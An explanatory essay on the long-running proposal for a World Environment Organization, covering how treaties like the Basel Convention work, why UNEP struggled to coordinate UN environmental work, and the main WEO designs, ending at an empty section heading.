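# The World Environment Organization Debate and What It Implies for a Single Body on Catastrophic Risk

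## Environmental treaties, UNEP and the idea of one organization

Governments deal with environmental problems that cross borders mainly by writing treaties. A multilateral environmental agreement (MEA) is a treaty among three or more states on such a problem. Hundreds are in force, on subjects from endangered species and fisheries to mercury and the climate. The larger ones usually have their own members, governing meeting and staff. The United Nations also has a general environmental body, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) in Nairobi. UNEP helped to start many of the treaties and houses the staff of some, but it does not govern them. Since 1970 scholars, ministers and presidents have proposed putting UNEP and the treaties under a single organization, but states have never created one. The proposed organization has had several names, of which World Environment Organization (WEO) is the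 most general.

The treaties are separate partly because nobody designed them as a set. Most deal with one issue because each arose from a particular threat that governments had identified at a particular time, according to InforMEA (2020), a shared information service for MEAs.

### One treaty from start to finish

The Basel Convention deals with hazardous waste moved across borders, especially to developing countries with limited means of handling it. Delegates to a conference in Basel adopted it on 22 March 1989 from a draft negotiated under UNEP, according to the conference's Final Act (UNEP, 1989). Adoption settled the treaty's wording but did not bind any state. States then had a year to sign, and 53 did, according to the UN treaty record in vLex's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*.

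A signature does not bind a state to the whole treaty either. To be fully bound, a government has to ratify the treaty by completing its own legal procedure and depositing a formal document with the UN Secretary-General. Under the treaty text in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, the convention took effect on the ninetieth day after the twentieth such deposit. This was 5 May 1992, a little over three years after adoption. The same undated record lists 189 parties, meaning states (and bodies such as the European Union) that have accepted the treaty.

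The Basel Convention requires prior informed consent for exports of hazardous waste. The exporting country must first notify the importing country and any country on the route in writing. The exporter may not ship until the importing country has consented in writing and confirmed that a contract exists for handling the waste soundly. SPREP, the environmental organization of the Pacific islands, calls this system the cornerstone of the convention. Parties may not trade such waste with non-parties unless they have a separate agreement that is no less strict.

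The Conference of the Parties (COP) is the meeting where a treaty's member states make decisions. Under the Basel Convention, each party has one vote. The COP reviews how well the treaty works, sets up committees and adopts amendments, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a three-quarters majority. Governments must then ratify each amendment, which binds only the states that do so. Ratification can take many years. For example, one Basel amendment bars a listed group of mainly industrialized countries from sending hazardous waste to all other countries, and it gave them until 31 December 1997 to end exports for recycling. It came into force on 5 December 2019, almost 22 years after that deadline.

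Changes to the technical annexes are faster because they take effect after six months for every party that has not objected. Parties used this procedure to put most plastic waste under the consent rule from 2021 and electronic waste from 2025. A merger that alters the treaties themselves would have to go through the slower procedure.

The secretariat, the permanent staff that serves a treaty or organization, does the work between meetings. Basel's secretariat prepares the COP, compiles reports, passes information between governments and, on request, helps them identify illegal shipments. Its listed functions do not include inspecting or penalizing. The treaty required the first COP to choose a secretariat from among willing existing international organizations, and the parties chose UNEP, which had filled the role in the interim. The staff therefore belong to UNEP, but the COP decides what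 they work on. Many of the later quarrels over consolidation stem from this divided authority.

The convention does not set a budget. The Conference of the Parties (COP) adopts by consensus the financial rules that determine each party's contribution. Funding for regional training centres is voluntary.

The national reports come last. Before the end of each calendar year, every party must report the amount and type of hazardous waste it exported and imported the year before, where the waste went, how it was disposed of, what accidents happened and what laws the government passed. A national office called the focal point files the report, and the secretariat assembles the results for the COP. IPS Noticias' *Líderes ambientales reclaman acción mundial unificada ante convergencia de tres COP* (2026) quoted Rolph Payet, the head of the Basel secretariat, still describing reporting as a "minefield",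 with formats that change and some users who prefer paper while others want digital platforms. He was speaking in Samarkand at a meeting of the Global Environment Facility, the fund that serves six of the main environmental treaties.

Nearly all large global environmental conventions have a conference of the parties (COP), a secretariat, a budget and a reporting duty, though small regional agreements often have fewer of these. A government that belongs to a dozen of the large conventions sends delegates, money and reports to each. Olivier and Morin (2025), in *Climate Mainstreaming in Environmental Treaties*, counted at least 383 environmental treaties with a COP or a similar body. Excluding the few that are mainly about climate, they collected 19,457 decisions that these bodies adopted between 1945 and 2025.

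### How many treaties there are

The number of environmental treaties depends on what one counts. The standard source is the International Environmental Agreements Database (IEADB), which Ronald Mitchell of the University of Oregon ran from 2002 to 2024 and which Université Laval in Quebec now hosts. Université Laval (2025) gives a total of nearly 3,000 environmental treaties, while the former IEADB site lists over 1,300 multilateral agreements, 2,200 bilateral ones and 250 of other kinds.

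The figure of 1,300 is too high for most purposes. IEADB's *Definitions* counts every amendment as an agreement and includes treaties that have ended or never came into force. For example, states agreed a treaty on pollution from ships in 1954, amended it in 1962, 1969 and 1971, replaced it in 1973, added a protocol in 1978 and have amended the result many times since. The database has a separate entry for each step. Its definition of "environmental" is also broad, including nuclear test bans and treaties on chemical and bacteriological weapons. *Treaty amendment procedures*, by Bélanger and Morin, draws on 691 multilateral agreements. A 2010 UN background paper, cited in Nyekwere's *Global Environmental Governance Reform* (2018), gives a figure of more than 500 treaties and other agreements.

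The practical question for a WEO concerns two or three dozen treaties, not the hundreds of uncoordinated ones its advocates speak of. Dodds (2025), a commentary in *UN Reform* written with Chris Spence, put the number of core global MEAs with broad participation at "perhaps only 20-30". This is an estimate, not a count, but Dodds and Spence have followed UN negotiations since the 1990s and other figures are close to theirs. CGTN (2025) reported that UNEP hosts 17 conventions and panels, and Dialogue Earth's *How the Global South tried to steer the recent UN Environment Assembly* reported that 19 conventions were represented at UNEP's governing assembly in December 2025. Environmental treaty-making also began to decline more than a decade ago, according to a summary of work by Veilleux and Morin in IEADB's *Research notes*.

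### A programme and an agency

Most WEO proposals would change UNEP's legal status. UNEP is a UN programme, a body created by the UN General Assembly and subordinate to it. The World Health Organization (WHO), by contrast, is a specialized agency, an international organization linked to the UN by agreement but with its own treaty, members and budget.

| | UN programme (UNEP) | Specialized agency (WHO) |
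|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A General Assembly resolution, which the Assembly can change | A founding treaty, plus an agreement with the UN |
| Membership | All 193 UN member states sit in its governing body | The states that join the founding treaty, which may be more or fewer than the UN's members |
| Funding | Mostly voluntary contributions | Dues that the members set for themselves, plus voluntary contributions |
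| Treaties | It can convene talks and prepare drafts; states adopt the text at a separate conference | Its assembly can adopt a treaty, which members then ratify |

The last row is the least familiar. WHO's assembly can adopt a convention by a two-thirds vote. On certain subjects, such as measures against the international spread of disease, it can also adopt regulations that bind every member that does not opt out. UNEP has no such power. For the Basel Convention, it brought governments together and supplied the draft, and the new COP took over once the treaty was in force. Dodds and Spence describe a general pattern in which treaties began under UNEP, gained their own governing bodies as states ratified them, and then operated independently of it.

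Voluntary funding does differ from compulsory dues, though advocates can overstate the contrast. UNEP's core account, the Environment Fund, depends on what states choose to give, and more than 100 of them gave in 2025, according to Radio Generation's *UNEP warns funding and staffing pressures threaten global environmental cooperation*. In December 2025 governments approved a UNEP budget of $1.1 billion for 2026 and 2027, up from $869 million for the previous two years, Dialogue Earth reported. Approving a budget doesn't guarantee that states will fund it, and a few months later UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said that the budget had tightened and staff had left. Compulsory dues would help, but states can fall behind on those too. The United States owed the UN $668 million at the end of 2024, according to Dodds and Spence.

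A specialized agency is also politically harder to create than a programme. The General Assembly can set up a programme by a vote, but an agency needs a new treaty, and a state that dislikes the idea can decline to join.

### From loose cooperation to full merger

In this literature, a regime is the set of rules, norms and decision procedures that states share on one issue. The ozone regime, for instance, consists of a framework convention, the Montreal Protocol, its amendments and the practices that have developed around them. Fragmentation is the division of one policy field among several institutions with different members, scope and rules.

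Mercury, for example, falls under more than one treaty. Basel lists it among the wastes it controls, while the Minamata Convention, a later treaty with its own COP and secretariat, covers mercury as such. Small-scale gold mining is one of the largest sources of mercury emissions and often takes place on indigenous peoples' land. IPS Noticias reported that Minamata's executive secretary, Monika Stankiewicz, argued at the Samarkand meeting that governments would also miss their biodiversity goals if they failed to involve those peoples in the work on mercury. Biodiversity falls under yet another convention. Nyekwere considers this kind of division harmful in itself, arguing that each COP sets standards with little regard for the effects on neighbouring fields. Other scholars dispute that, and calling the system fragmented does not settle whether it is harmful.

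The least ambitious way for states to respond to fragmentation is to leave every treaty as it is and share information. InforMEA does this by collecting treaty texts, national laws and training courses on one website. A standing committee goes somewhat further. UNEP coordinates the environmental work of other UN bodies through one such committee, the Environment Management Group, whose members can compare plans but keep their own budgets and mandates.

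Clustering goes further still, with states combining the meetings, staff or work of a few related treaties while each treaty stays legally separate. The main example is the Basel Convention, whose secretariat now also serves the Rotterdam Convention, on trade in hazardous chemicals, and the Stockholm Convention, on pollutants that persist in the environment. The three hold their COPs together, though a country can still belong to one and not the others.

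Consolidation means putting several regimes under one organization. In a light version, the organization houses all the secretariats and the COPs go on deciding as before. In a full merger, one treaty, one membership and one assembly replace the separate ones. Labour law is between the two. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a specialized agency, administers all the international labour conventions, and none of them has its own secretariat. Nyekwere uses this comparison to argue for a WEO. But each labour convention still binds only the states that ratify it, so the ILO is well short of a full merger. Proposals for a WEO vary along this range, and people who argue for or against "one organization" often have different versions in mind.

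### The debate in outline

The idea dates from 1970, when the American diplomat George Kennan called in *Foreign Affairs* for an international environmental agency run by a small group of advanced nations. The 1972 UN conference in Stockholm led to a more modest body, UNEP, with a mandate to coordinate the work of others. Its creation quieted the discussion for some years. On 23 June 1997 Brazil, Germany, Singapore and South Africa jointly proposed a global umbrella organization for the environment with UNEP as a major pillar.

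France then became the chief sponsor. In 2007 President Jacques Chirac read out an appeal, supported by 46 countries, to turn UNEP into a UN Environment Organization on the model of WHO. The United States, China, India, Russia and Brazil were not among them. In 2012 governments at the Rio+20 conference kept UNEP a programme and opened its governing body to every UN member state. The question came back in 2025, when the UN Secretary-General launched the UN80 reform drive, described in *UNGA80* from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). IISD's *UN80 Update Addresses Efforts to Reform Environmental Governance* reports that the first findings of UN80's review of environmental governance again point to fragmentation.

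Some writers now make a similar proposal for global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of serious harm to humanity worldwide. Biological weapons, nuclear tests and pandemics each have their own treaties or agencies, with different members and very different powers. These writers want an umbrella body, one international institution responsible for several such risks. Governments have had more than fifty years to create an equivalent for the environment, where the treaties already existed and many had begun under the same UN body, and they declined each time. What this implies for the newer proposal depends heavily on whether they declined because the idea was bad, because the bargaining failed, or because looser arrangements gave them most of what they wanted.

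## How UNEP was meant to coordinate environmental work, and why it fell short

When governments set up UNEP, other UN bodies were already working on parts of the environment. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) dealt with farming, forests and fisheries, WHO with health, and the World Meteorological Organization with the atmosphere. The UN General Assembly's *Institutional and financial arrangements for international environmental co-operation* (resolution 2997, 1972) left this work with those bodies and gave UNEP the job of coordinating it. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 15 December 1972 by 116 votes to none, with 10 abstentions, according to its voting record. Much of the later case for a WEO rests on the claim that this design failed.

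### The 1972 design

The resolution gave UNEP a governing council, a staff, a fund and a committee for dealing with other agencies.

The General Assembly elected the Governing Council's 58 member states for three-year terms. The Stockholm conference had recommended 54 members, according to the United Nations text. Each region had a fixed number of seats, from 16 for Africa down to 6 for Eastern Europe. The Council's job was to recommend policies, give general guidance to environmental programmes across the UN and watch for new problems. It also had to track how environmental measures affected developing countries, including any extra costs. It reported to the Assembly each year through the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC).

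Governments wanted a "small secretariat". Its head, the Executive Director, had to coordinate the UN's environmental programmes, review their progress and judge how well they worked. The Assembly elected Maurice Strong, the Canadian who had organized the Stockholm conference, as the first Executive Director. The UN's regular budget paid for the Council's meetings and the core staff.

The Environment Fund, which opened on 1 January 1973, paid programme costs and was UNEP's main means of influence. It could pay all or part of the cost of other UN bodies' new environmental work, such as monitoring, research and training. The Governing Council approved the Fund's spending every year, so agencies that wanted the money had a reason to do what the Council wanted.

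The committee, called the Environment Co-ordination Board, came under the Administrative Committee on Co-ordination, where the heads of the UN agencies met. UNEP's Executive Director chaired the Board, which was to meet periodically, secure cooperation among all the bodies that ran environmental programmes, and report once a year to the Governing Council.

### What UNEP could ask of other agencies

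The resolution's wording shows the limits of UNEP's authority. The Assembly "decides" what UNEP's own council, staff and fund will do, but it only "invites" the other UN organizations to plan their environmental work together. The resolution does not oblige the FAO or WHO to report to UNEP individually, or to submit a plan or budget for its approval. The Board's annual report was the only regular account of their work that UNEP's council could expect.

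Suppose UNEP wanted the FAO to change a programme on pesticides. The Executive Director could advise the FAO's governing body, raise the matter at the Board and offer money from the Fund for an alternative. If the FAO still declined, the Executive Director could tell the Governing Council, which could adopt a recommendation and mention the dispute in its annual report. ECOSOC could add comments before passing the report to the General Assembly. The matter would end there, because under the UN Charter the Assembly can only make recommendations to a specialized agency such as the FAO, and the resolution sets no penalty for refusing at any stage.

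An agency head would often have had good reason to refuse. The FAO's director answers to the FAO's member states, which approve its programme and expect its staff to carry it out. A government could in principle instruct its delegates to the FAO and to UNEP to take the same position. The resolution called on governments to coordinate their own environmental policy for this purpose, but could not compel them to.

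The Board's present-day successor is the Environment Management Group (EMG), which dates from 2001. Hunte (2025), in *Review of management and administration in the United Nations Environment Programme*, a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, counted 52 members, including most UN bodies and the secretariats of the global MEAs. UNEP's Executive Director chairs the EMG, as was the case with the Board. The group mainly pools data and looks for areas where its members' work is complementary. Its recent products include common approaches to biodiversity and to pollution.

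The EMG is weaker than the Board was in one respect. The Board came under the committee of agency heads, while the EMG has no reporting line to that committee's successor, the Chief Executives Board. Hunte suggested considering such a line as part of a review of the group's terms of reference. It might bring the EMG's proposals to people who can commit an agency's staff and money, though the agencies could still reject them.

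Little of UNEP's formal cooperation is with other UN bodies. According to Hunte, agreements with UN bodies made up only 5 per cent of the partnership agreements on UNEP's register in January 2022, and two-thirds of them were with four bodies. This is a rough measure, because agencies can work together without such an agreement and UNEP had no central record of its joint programmes. The lack of a record also suggests that UNEP was falling short on coordination, the task it was founded to do.

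### Why the treaties became independent

Resolution 2997 gave UNEP the task of coordinating programmes "within the United Nations system" and does not mention treaties. A conference of the parties (COP) belongs to its treaty, not to the UN system. When UNEP brought governments together to negotiate the Basel Convention, it therefore helped create a COP that its mandate did not cover.

Each COP approves its own plans and budget, and UNEP provides support services to the secretariat, as Hunte explains in the longer edition of the 2025 review. One reason governments would want this arrangement is that a treaty's members can differ from those of UNEP's Governing Council. The United States had a seat on the first Council but has never ratified the Basel Convention. If the Council had controlled Basel's budget, states outside the treaty would have helped decide how to spend its members' money.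 This objection would not apply to a treaty with universal membership, but few treaties have that.

UNEP now administers 15 treaty secretariats and two action plans on this basis, most of them away from Nairobi. The divided authority over their staff causes friction. Secretariats told Hunte that UNEP's headquarters added checks to decisions they thought were theirs, such as hiring professional staff up to a middle grade. The secretariats also have no representative on the four-person committee that advises on how to divide UNEP's core funding. In a staff survey, 47 per cent of respondents in the secretariats said they had confidence in UNEP's senior management, compared with 55 per cent at headquarters and 61 per cent in field offices.

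UNEP's governing body has some claim to oversee the treaties, because under a set of measures called the Cartagena Package it is supposed to review their effectiveness regularly. Inomata and Cazeau (2014), in *Post-Rio+20 review of environmental governance within the United Nations system*, found that it was not regularly getting reports it needed for those reviews. The secretariats of the three Rio conventions, on climate, biodiversity and desertification, reported every year to the General Assembly but not regularly to UNEP's governing body. The inspectors recommended that the Assembly let the governing body consider those reports. Even then, UNEP could have commented on a convention's work but not changed its programme or budget.

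### Three inspections

The Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), an external oversight body for the whole UN system, has reviewed UNEP's position three times. *Management Review of Environmental Governance within the United Nations System* (2008), the first of these reviews, found that UNEP lacked the authority to make the treaties work together, despite its mandate, according to Inomata and Cazeau's summary. It also found that the UN had no clear division of labour between environmental and development bodies, and no common planning system that linked programmes to money. Ties between the treaties and the development agencies were weak, so the treaties' standards often failed to reach national programmes.

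For the 2014 review, Inomata and Cazeau surveyed 28 UN bodies and 21 secretariats of treaties and funding mechanisms. They asked about 29 areas of environmental action and seven stages of work, from assessing a problem to writing binding rules and putting them into practice. The answers showed considerable overlap between setting standards and running projects. Interest was highest in subjects with wide media coverage, such as climate change and the green economy, and lower in desertification, disaster reduction and the needs of small island states.

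This evidence is stronger for crowding than for waste. Two bodies that both report work on climate policy may be doing different things, possibly in different countries. Inomata and Cazeau thought agencies could save money by planning their activities together from the start. But they found no reliable, consistent statistics on spending on those activities, so they could not say how much money the overlap wasted, if any.

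The inspectors found progress since 2008. UNEP had a standing agreement with the UN Development Programme, the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions had integrated their management, and all UN members could now sit on UNEP's governing body, the UN Environment Assembly (UNEA). But they concluded that most of the 2008 findings still held. More than forty years after resolution 2997, the UN still had no overview of which UN bodies and treaties did what. One of the inspectors' 13 recommendations was that UNEP report on this every two years so that governments could agree on a division of labour.

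The 2025 review covers UNEP's own management but not the governance of the treaties. Hunte studied internal documents, sent questionnaires to managers and treaty secretariats, and interviewed senior staff and outside experts between November 2024 and February 2025. More than 1,000 UNEP personnel took part, and the staff survey had a margin of error of 3 per cent. Opening the governing body to every state was one of the main changes that Inomata and Cazeau had welcomed, but too few government delegates responded for Hunte to judge whether it had improved the body.

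Other findings suggest that member states give UNEP limited direction. UNEA meets for one week every two years, and it made few decisions about UNEP's management in the three sessions before the review. Between sessions, a committee of national representatives in Nairobi is responsible for giving direction, but its power to make decisions is unclear. At the time of the review, 44 of the 193 UN members had not asked for accreditation to the committee. Hunte's first recommendation was that UNEA clarify what the committee may do.

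UNEP's *Management Response* (2025) accepted all five of the formal recommendations addressed to the Executive Director, on matters such as delegating authority, raising money and appointing a chief risk officer. The other three concerned UNEP's governing bodies, so UNEP left those to them. It also noted the 27 informal suggestions in the longer edition and reported that work on them was under way. None of the eight formal recommendations would give UNEP more authority over other agencies or the treaties than it had in 1972.

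### Money and staff

UNEP's approved budget was $872.9 million for 2022–23, and UNEA approved the same amount for 2024–25. (Dialogue Earth's figure is slightly lower.) Income in 2022–23 was $1.35 billion, far above the budget. Part of the gap may come from accounting, because UNEP records a pledge covering several years as income in the year the donor confirms it. The breakdown of that income, from Hunte, shows how little of it UNEP could allocate freely:

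| Source of income, 2022–23 | Share | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Earmarked contributions | 43% | Projects or broad themes that the donor chooses |
| Global Environment Facility | 38% | Specific projects |
| Green Climate Fund | 3% | Specific projects |
| Core money: UN regular budget, Environment Fund and charges for supporting programmes | 16% | UNEP's own priorities and running costs |

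UN members had set themselves a target of at least 30 per cent core funding across the UN system, and UNEP had about half that share. The UN's regular budget provides only about 3 per cent of UNEP's income, even though that contribution has almost tripled in twelve years.

The Environment Fund was intended in 1972 to pay other agencies for new work. Its approved level is $100 million a year, but it has never reached its planned amount. In 2002, UNEP's governing body tried to make its funding more reliable by suggesting a contribution for each state, based partly on what that state pays to the UN. Contributions stayed voluntary, and the shortfall continued. Ninety-four states had paid by the end of 2024, but ten contributors provided about three-quarters of the money.

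Project money has changed what UNEP does. Governments did not originally expect it to run projects, but it had more than 600 under way by the end of 2024. Earmarked contributions rose from $171.8 million in 2012 to $281.8 million in 2024. Hunte warns that earmarking makes it hard for managers to set priorities or drop old ones. UNEP has tried to loosen the conditions by offering donors broad thematic funds, but at the end of 2024 these held only $30 million, from five countries.

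UNEP's workforce grew with its projects, from 2,052 people in 2020 to 2,833 in 2024, an increase of 38 per cent. Regular staff rose only from 1,268 to 1,383. Most of the growth was in people on non-staff contracts, who increased from 784 to 1,450 and now outnumber regular staff.

Cuts have since followed this expansion. In April 2025 the Executive Director began a review to fit UNEP's work and structure into what UNEP calls a "reduced budget envelope" of $70 million. That sum can cover only part of UNEP's finances, since the whole budget is several times larger. In the first two phases, which ended by August, UNEP looked for savings, including in staff posts. It had also planned to place 19 people in UN country teams, but it reduced the number to six for lack of money and then put the scheme on hold. Governments later approved a larger budget for 2026–27, but it will depend on the same kinds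 of contribution.

### Competing explanations

Advocates of a WEO often blame UNEP's weak coordination on its status as a UN programme. If UNEP were a specialized agency, its director would deal with the heads of the FAO and WHO as an equal. However, specialized agencies cannot give each other orders. WHO cannot make the FAO change a pesticide programme, and an upgraded UNEP could not either. The treaties' COPs would also keep their powers unless the parties gave them up.

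UNEP's history also counts against this explanation. It was a programme both when it led the talks on the Basel Convention in the 1980s and when the inspectors criticized it in 2008. An unchanged legal form can limit what an organization achieves, but it cannot explain why UNEP did well at some tasks and times and poorly at others. UNICEF, the UN children's fund, is also a subsidiary of the General Assembly that relies on voluntary contributions, yet it is many times larger than UNEP.

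Maria Ivanova, a scholar of environmental governance, has made the main historical case against blaming UNEP's legal form for its shortcomings. In *UNEP in Global Environmental Governance*, Ivanova (2010) argues that the founders' plan was ambitious but pragmatic, and attributes UNEP's mixed record to its design, leadership and location. In *The Untold Story of the World's Leading Environment Institution*, a history of UNEP's first fifty years, she rejects the common view that UNEP was "deficient by design". She argues that the founders made UNEP a subsidiary body so that it would be quick and flexible at the centre of the UN, setting norms and studying policy while other organizations did the practical work. In her view, it has delivered on much of its mandate, though not all.

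The article counts design among the causes and the book denies that the design was deficient, but these views are compatible. An organization's design includes its tasks, funding and links to other bodies as well as its legal status, and any of these can limit its performance without making failure inevitable. The book's verdict also depends on what UNEP was for. If its job was to identify problems and get governments to negotiate, the treaties are its main success, and their independence is a normal result. UNEP achieved much less as a coordinator, and the JIU's findings from 2008 and 2014 are hard to reconcile with a favourable verdict on that part of its mandate.

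Funding explains more than legal status does about why UNEP fell short. UNEP lacked money that it could spend as it chose, which the 1972 design relied on for influence over other agencies. Its total income was well over its budget in 2022–23, so the usual complaint that it is simply short of money is mistaken. But voluntary funding cannot explain why the COPs control their own budgets, and they would still do so if UNEP had compulsory dues.

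The growth of other bodies made the shortage more serious. UN and other multilateral funding for the environment rose from $1.8 billion in 2006 to $4.0 billion in 2012, according to Inomata and Cazeau. Even a full Environment Fund of $100 million would have been 2.5 per cent of the 2012 total. Agencies with their own donors have little need for UNEP's money, so they have little reason to accept its guidance. UNEP's founders expected it to pay others to carry out environmental projects, but it now gets 38 per cent of its own income from another body, the Global Environment Facility.

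UNEP's distance from the bodies it is meant to coordinate probably matters too, though the effect is harder to measure. Its headquarters are in Nairobi, a location that matters politically to developing countries, while many of the agencies and treaty secretariats it deals with are in Europe. Hunte found that only 94 of the states accredited to UNEP's committee of representatives had a mission in Nairobi. UNEP has partly adapted by putting staff elsewhere. Only 53 per cent work in Nairobi, and more than half of the climate division is in other cities, mainly Paris and Geneva. This makes it easier to meet donors and other agencies but gives UNEP no say over their programmes.

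Leadership is the hardest of these causes to test. A persuasive director matters more in an organization that cannot give orders, and differences between directors could explain changes in performance that legal status cannot. The inspections offer little evidence either way, since they describe the organization at particular moments and the 2025 survey covers only the current management. The argument that leadership mattered depends mainly on Ivanova's historical work.

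The best-supported explanation for why UNEP fell short is that it lacked authority over agencies and COPs that answer to their own member states. It also had little uncommitted money to win their cooperation, which made the problem worse. Turning UNEP into a specialized agency might bring it more money but would not give it that authority. States would have to give the new organization some control over the treaties' programmes and budgets, which they could do only treaty by treaty or through a new agreement that replaced the old ones.

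## What a World Environment Organization was designed to do

The designs for a WEO differ most in how much control it would have had over environmental treaties. Lodefalk and Whalley (2002), in *Reviewing Proposals for a World Environmental Organisation*, counted 17 proposals from the previous ten years. Some did little more than suggest considering a reorganization of existing bodies, while others described an organization that would draft global policies and treaties. Many responded to complaints that environmental rules emerged slowly and without much coordination, and that trade had a far stronger organization than the environment did.

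### Biermann's three models

Frank Biermann, a political scientist and long-standing advocate of a WEO, distinguishes three models: cooperation, centralization and hierarchy.

In the cooperation model, states turn UNEP into a full international organization but leave the treaties and the other UN agencies as they are. In the centralization model, states also move treaties, and perhaps parts of other agencies, into the organization so that one governing body can set priorities across them. In the hierarchy model, the organization can make decisions that bind even states that voted against them, and it can act against states that do not comply. The Hague Declaration of 1989 came close to the hierarchy model. Nyekwere describes it as calling for an authoritative body on the atmosphere with some form of majority rule.

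Biermann (2001), in *The Emerging Debate on the Need for a World Environment Organization*, argued that cooperation was the best option for the next decade. In the long run, he wanted the organization to integrate the treaties, as he thought the World Trade Organization (WTO) had integrated the main trade agreements. The German Advisory Council on Global Change suggested a similar sequence that year. It proposed to upgrade UNEP first and, if that was not enough, to consider placing the treaties' COPs under a common framework convention.

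This order puts the easier step first, but it postpones some of the benefits that advocates promise. Delegates working on the ozone treaties have met in Vienna, Montreal, Nairobi, Bangkok and Ouagadougou, and developing countries cannot afford to send enough experts to every meeting. Nyekwere argues that a WEO would let these countries keep specialized "environmental embassies" at its seat. The embassies would save money only if the treaty meetings were held there, and under the cooperation model each COP could keep meeting elsewhere.

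Biermann and Udo Simonis also proposed a broader version in *Institutional Reform of International Environmental Policy* (2000), a World Environment and Development Organization within the UN, partly to strengthen developing countries' capacity to act. In an earlier version of the plan, they borrowed the voting rule of the fund that helps developing countries carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone. If the fund's members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority of the developed countries and a majority of the developing ones, so neither group can outvote the other.

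### Kennan, Palmer and Esty

George Kennan's 1970 proposal does not fit neatly into any of the three models. *To Prevent a World Wasteland*, which a law review reprinted as Kennan (1971), listed four jobs that existing bodies did badly or not at all: collecting and sharing environmental information, coordinating research and programmes already under way, setting international standards, and making rules for places that no state governs, such as the high seas and outer space.

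Within countries, Kennan's agency would have pressed governments to adopt standards and helped them overcome opposition at home, but it could not have given them orders. On the high seas and in space, it would have needed real power. Kennan thought the world might have to license use of the seabed, replace national ship registers with a single international one and send out international patrol vessels. All of this would have required a treaty first.

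Experts with no national mandate would have made the main decisions. Kennan accepted that governments would eventually bargain over environmental measures, but he wanted scientists to establish what the environment needed before the bargaining began. He also wanted to keep the agency apart from bodies that promote development. Many people at the UN thought conservation belonged inside those bodies, where staff could build it into projects from the start. Kennan replied that the job needed a "watchdog" with no competing duties.

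Kennan wanted a single agency because he expected strong resistance from governments and industries. He thought one organization, backed by the leading industrial and maritime powers, might have the prestige to overcome it, whereas fifty or a hundred separate ones would be too complicated for the public to follow. He wanted the agency to review the work of the existing bodies and find the gaps rather than merge those bodies, because he thought any attempt to centralize them completely would fail.

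Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand, focused on how states make environmental law. In *New Ways to Make International Environmental Law* (1992) he called the existing methods slow, cumbersome and expensive. His International Environment Organization would have been a UN specialized agency modelled loosely on the International Labour Organization (ILO). The American lawyer Lawrence Levien had already worked out the idea of using the ILO as a model in 1972. Each country would have sent four delegates, with two from its government, one from business and one from environmental organizations. According to Lodefalk and Whalley, decisions would have needed a two-thirds majority, so a few reluctant states could not have blocked them. New Zealand had been one of the 24 signatories of the Hague Declaration, but by late 1991 Palmer saw no political will to create such an organization.

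Daniel Esty, an American environmental lawyer, proposed a Global Environmental Organization in 1994 to satisfy both environmentalists and supporters of trade. In the early 1990s, environmentalists saw the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, as a threat to environmental laws, and they wanted an organization that could stand up to it. Supporters of trade hoped that better environmental institutions would discourage governments from using trade barriers to protect the environment. Esty modeled his organization on GATT, including its practice of deciding by agreement among all members. This would have reassured governments worried about being outvoted, but it would also have given every member a veto.

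In 2001 Esty and Maria Ivanova, the historian of UNEP, proposed a narrower organization that would deal only with pollution and natural resources on a global scale. National governments would have kept responsibility for problems that many countries have but can each solve alone, such as dirty drinking water. The two kinds of problem aren't always easy to separate. A forest inside one country's borders, for example, absorbs carbon for the whole world.

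### The UNEO and an open door for treaties

In the 2000s, France and the European Union wanted to turn UNEP into a specialized agency, the United Nations Environment Organization (UNEO). The UNEO belongs to the cooperation model because it would have left the COPs in control of the treaties. President Chirac had gone further in 1998, when he suggested that UNEP bring together the secretariats of the main conventions and gradually become a "World Authority" based on a general convention.

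The legal scholar Steve Charnovitz worked out a version between these two in more detail than most advocates. His *A World Environment Organization* (2002) first ruled out a complete merger, which would have had to absorb hundreds of treaties, the FAO's fishery and forestry programmes, and the pollution work of the UN's shipping agency. No major government has an environment ministry that broad, and agencies for health, labour and trade would still need their own environmental staff. He therefore proposed consolidating some bodies and leaving many others outside.

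UNEP could either become a division of the WEO, keeping its name, programmes and Nairobi headquarters, or dissolve into the new organization over time. Charnovitz expected the second option to integrate programmes better because it would involve more reorganization. States could set up the WEO as a specialized agency. Alternatively, the UN General Assembly could create it as a subsidiary body, giving it some of an agency's autonomy while keeping it at the centre of the UN.

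Charnovitz used the ILO as a model for the governing body. All ILO members meet once a year, and a smaller body of 28 governments holds three longer sessions. He doubted that a large assembly of environment ministers could run an organization, though governments opened UNEP's governing body to every UN member a decade later. He also suggested two chief executives, one to manage the organization and one to represent it. A forum with one elected politician from each country would question them and might call in outsiders, such as the president of the World Bank.

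Charnovitz's plan gave business and environmental groups a smaller role than Palmer's, because he did not think governments would let them vote as equals. He instead proposed advisory committees organized by subject. The one on biodiversity, for example, could include biologists, economists, indigenous peoples and companies. He thought a WEO would not be worth the effort if it repeated UNEP's structure, with governments as the only participants.

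Charnovitz's WEO would have had ten functions: planning, gathering and assessing data, spreading information, scientific research, setting standards and policy, helping countries exchange commitments, responding to crises, reviewing compliance, settling disputes and evaluation. Most of these overlap with work that UNEP or the treaties already do. For disputes, he preferred the compliance reviews that many environmental treaties use, because they are less confrontational and can lead directly to technical help. He rejected the popular idea of copying the WTO, where a country that wins a case may be allowed to restrict trade with the loser.

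Charnovitz proposed inviting the treaties into the WEO, with each COP deciding whether to join and on what terms. A COP could share only some services with the WEO or place itself under the WEO's authority. He took the idea from the 1948 charter of the International Trade Organization, which never came into force but would have let other intergovernmental bodies transfer all or part of their functions and resources to that organization. He expected many COPs to join because he thought the parties to their treaties would also belong to the WEO.

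Each COP could choose whether to join the WEO, so no treaty would be forced in, but nobody can know in advance how much the organization would do. If few COPs joined, it would be close to the UNEO. Charnovitz gave a reason they might hesitate. The treaties had developed more new methods over the previous thirty years than older organizations such as the WHO and the ILO, and their autonomy may have helped. He also did not promise that a WEO would have more money than the existing bodies.

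### An organization that brokers payments

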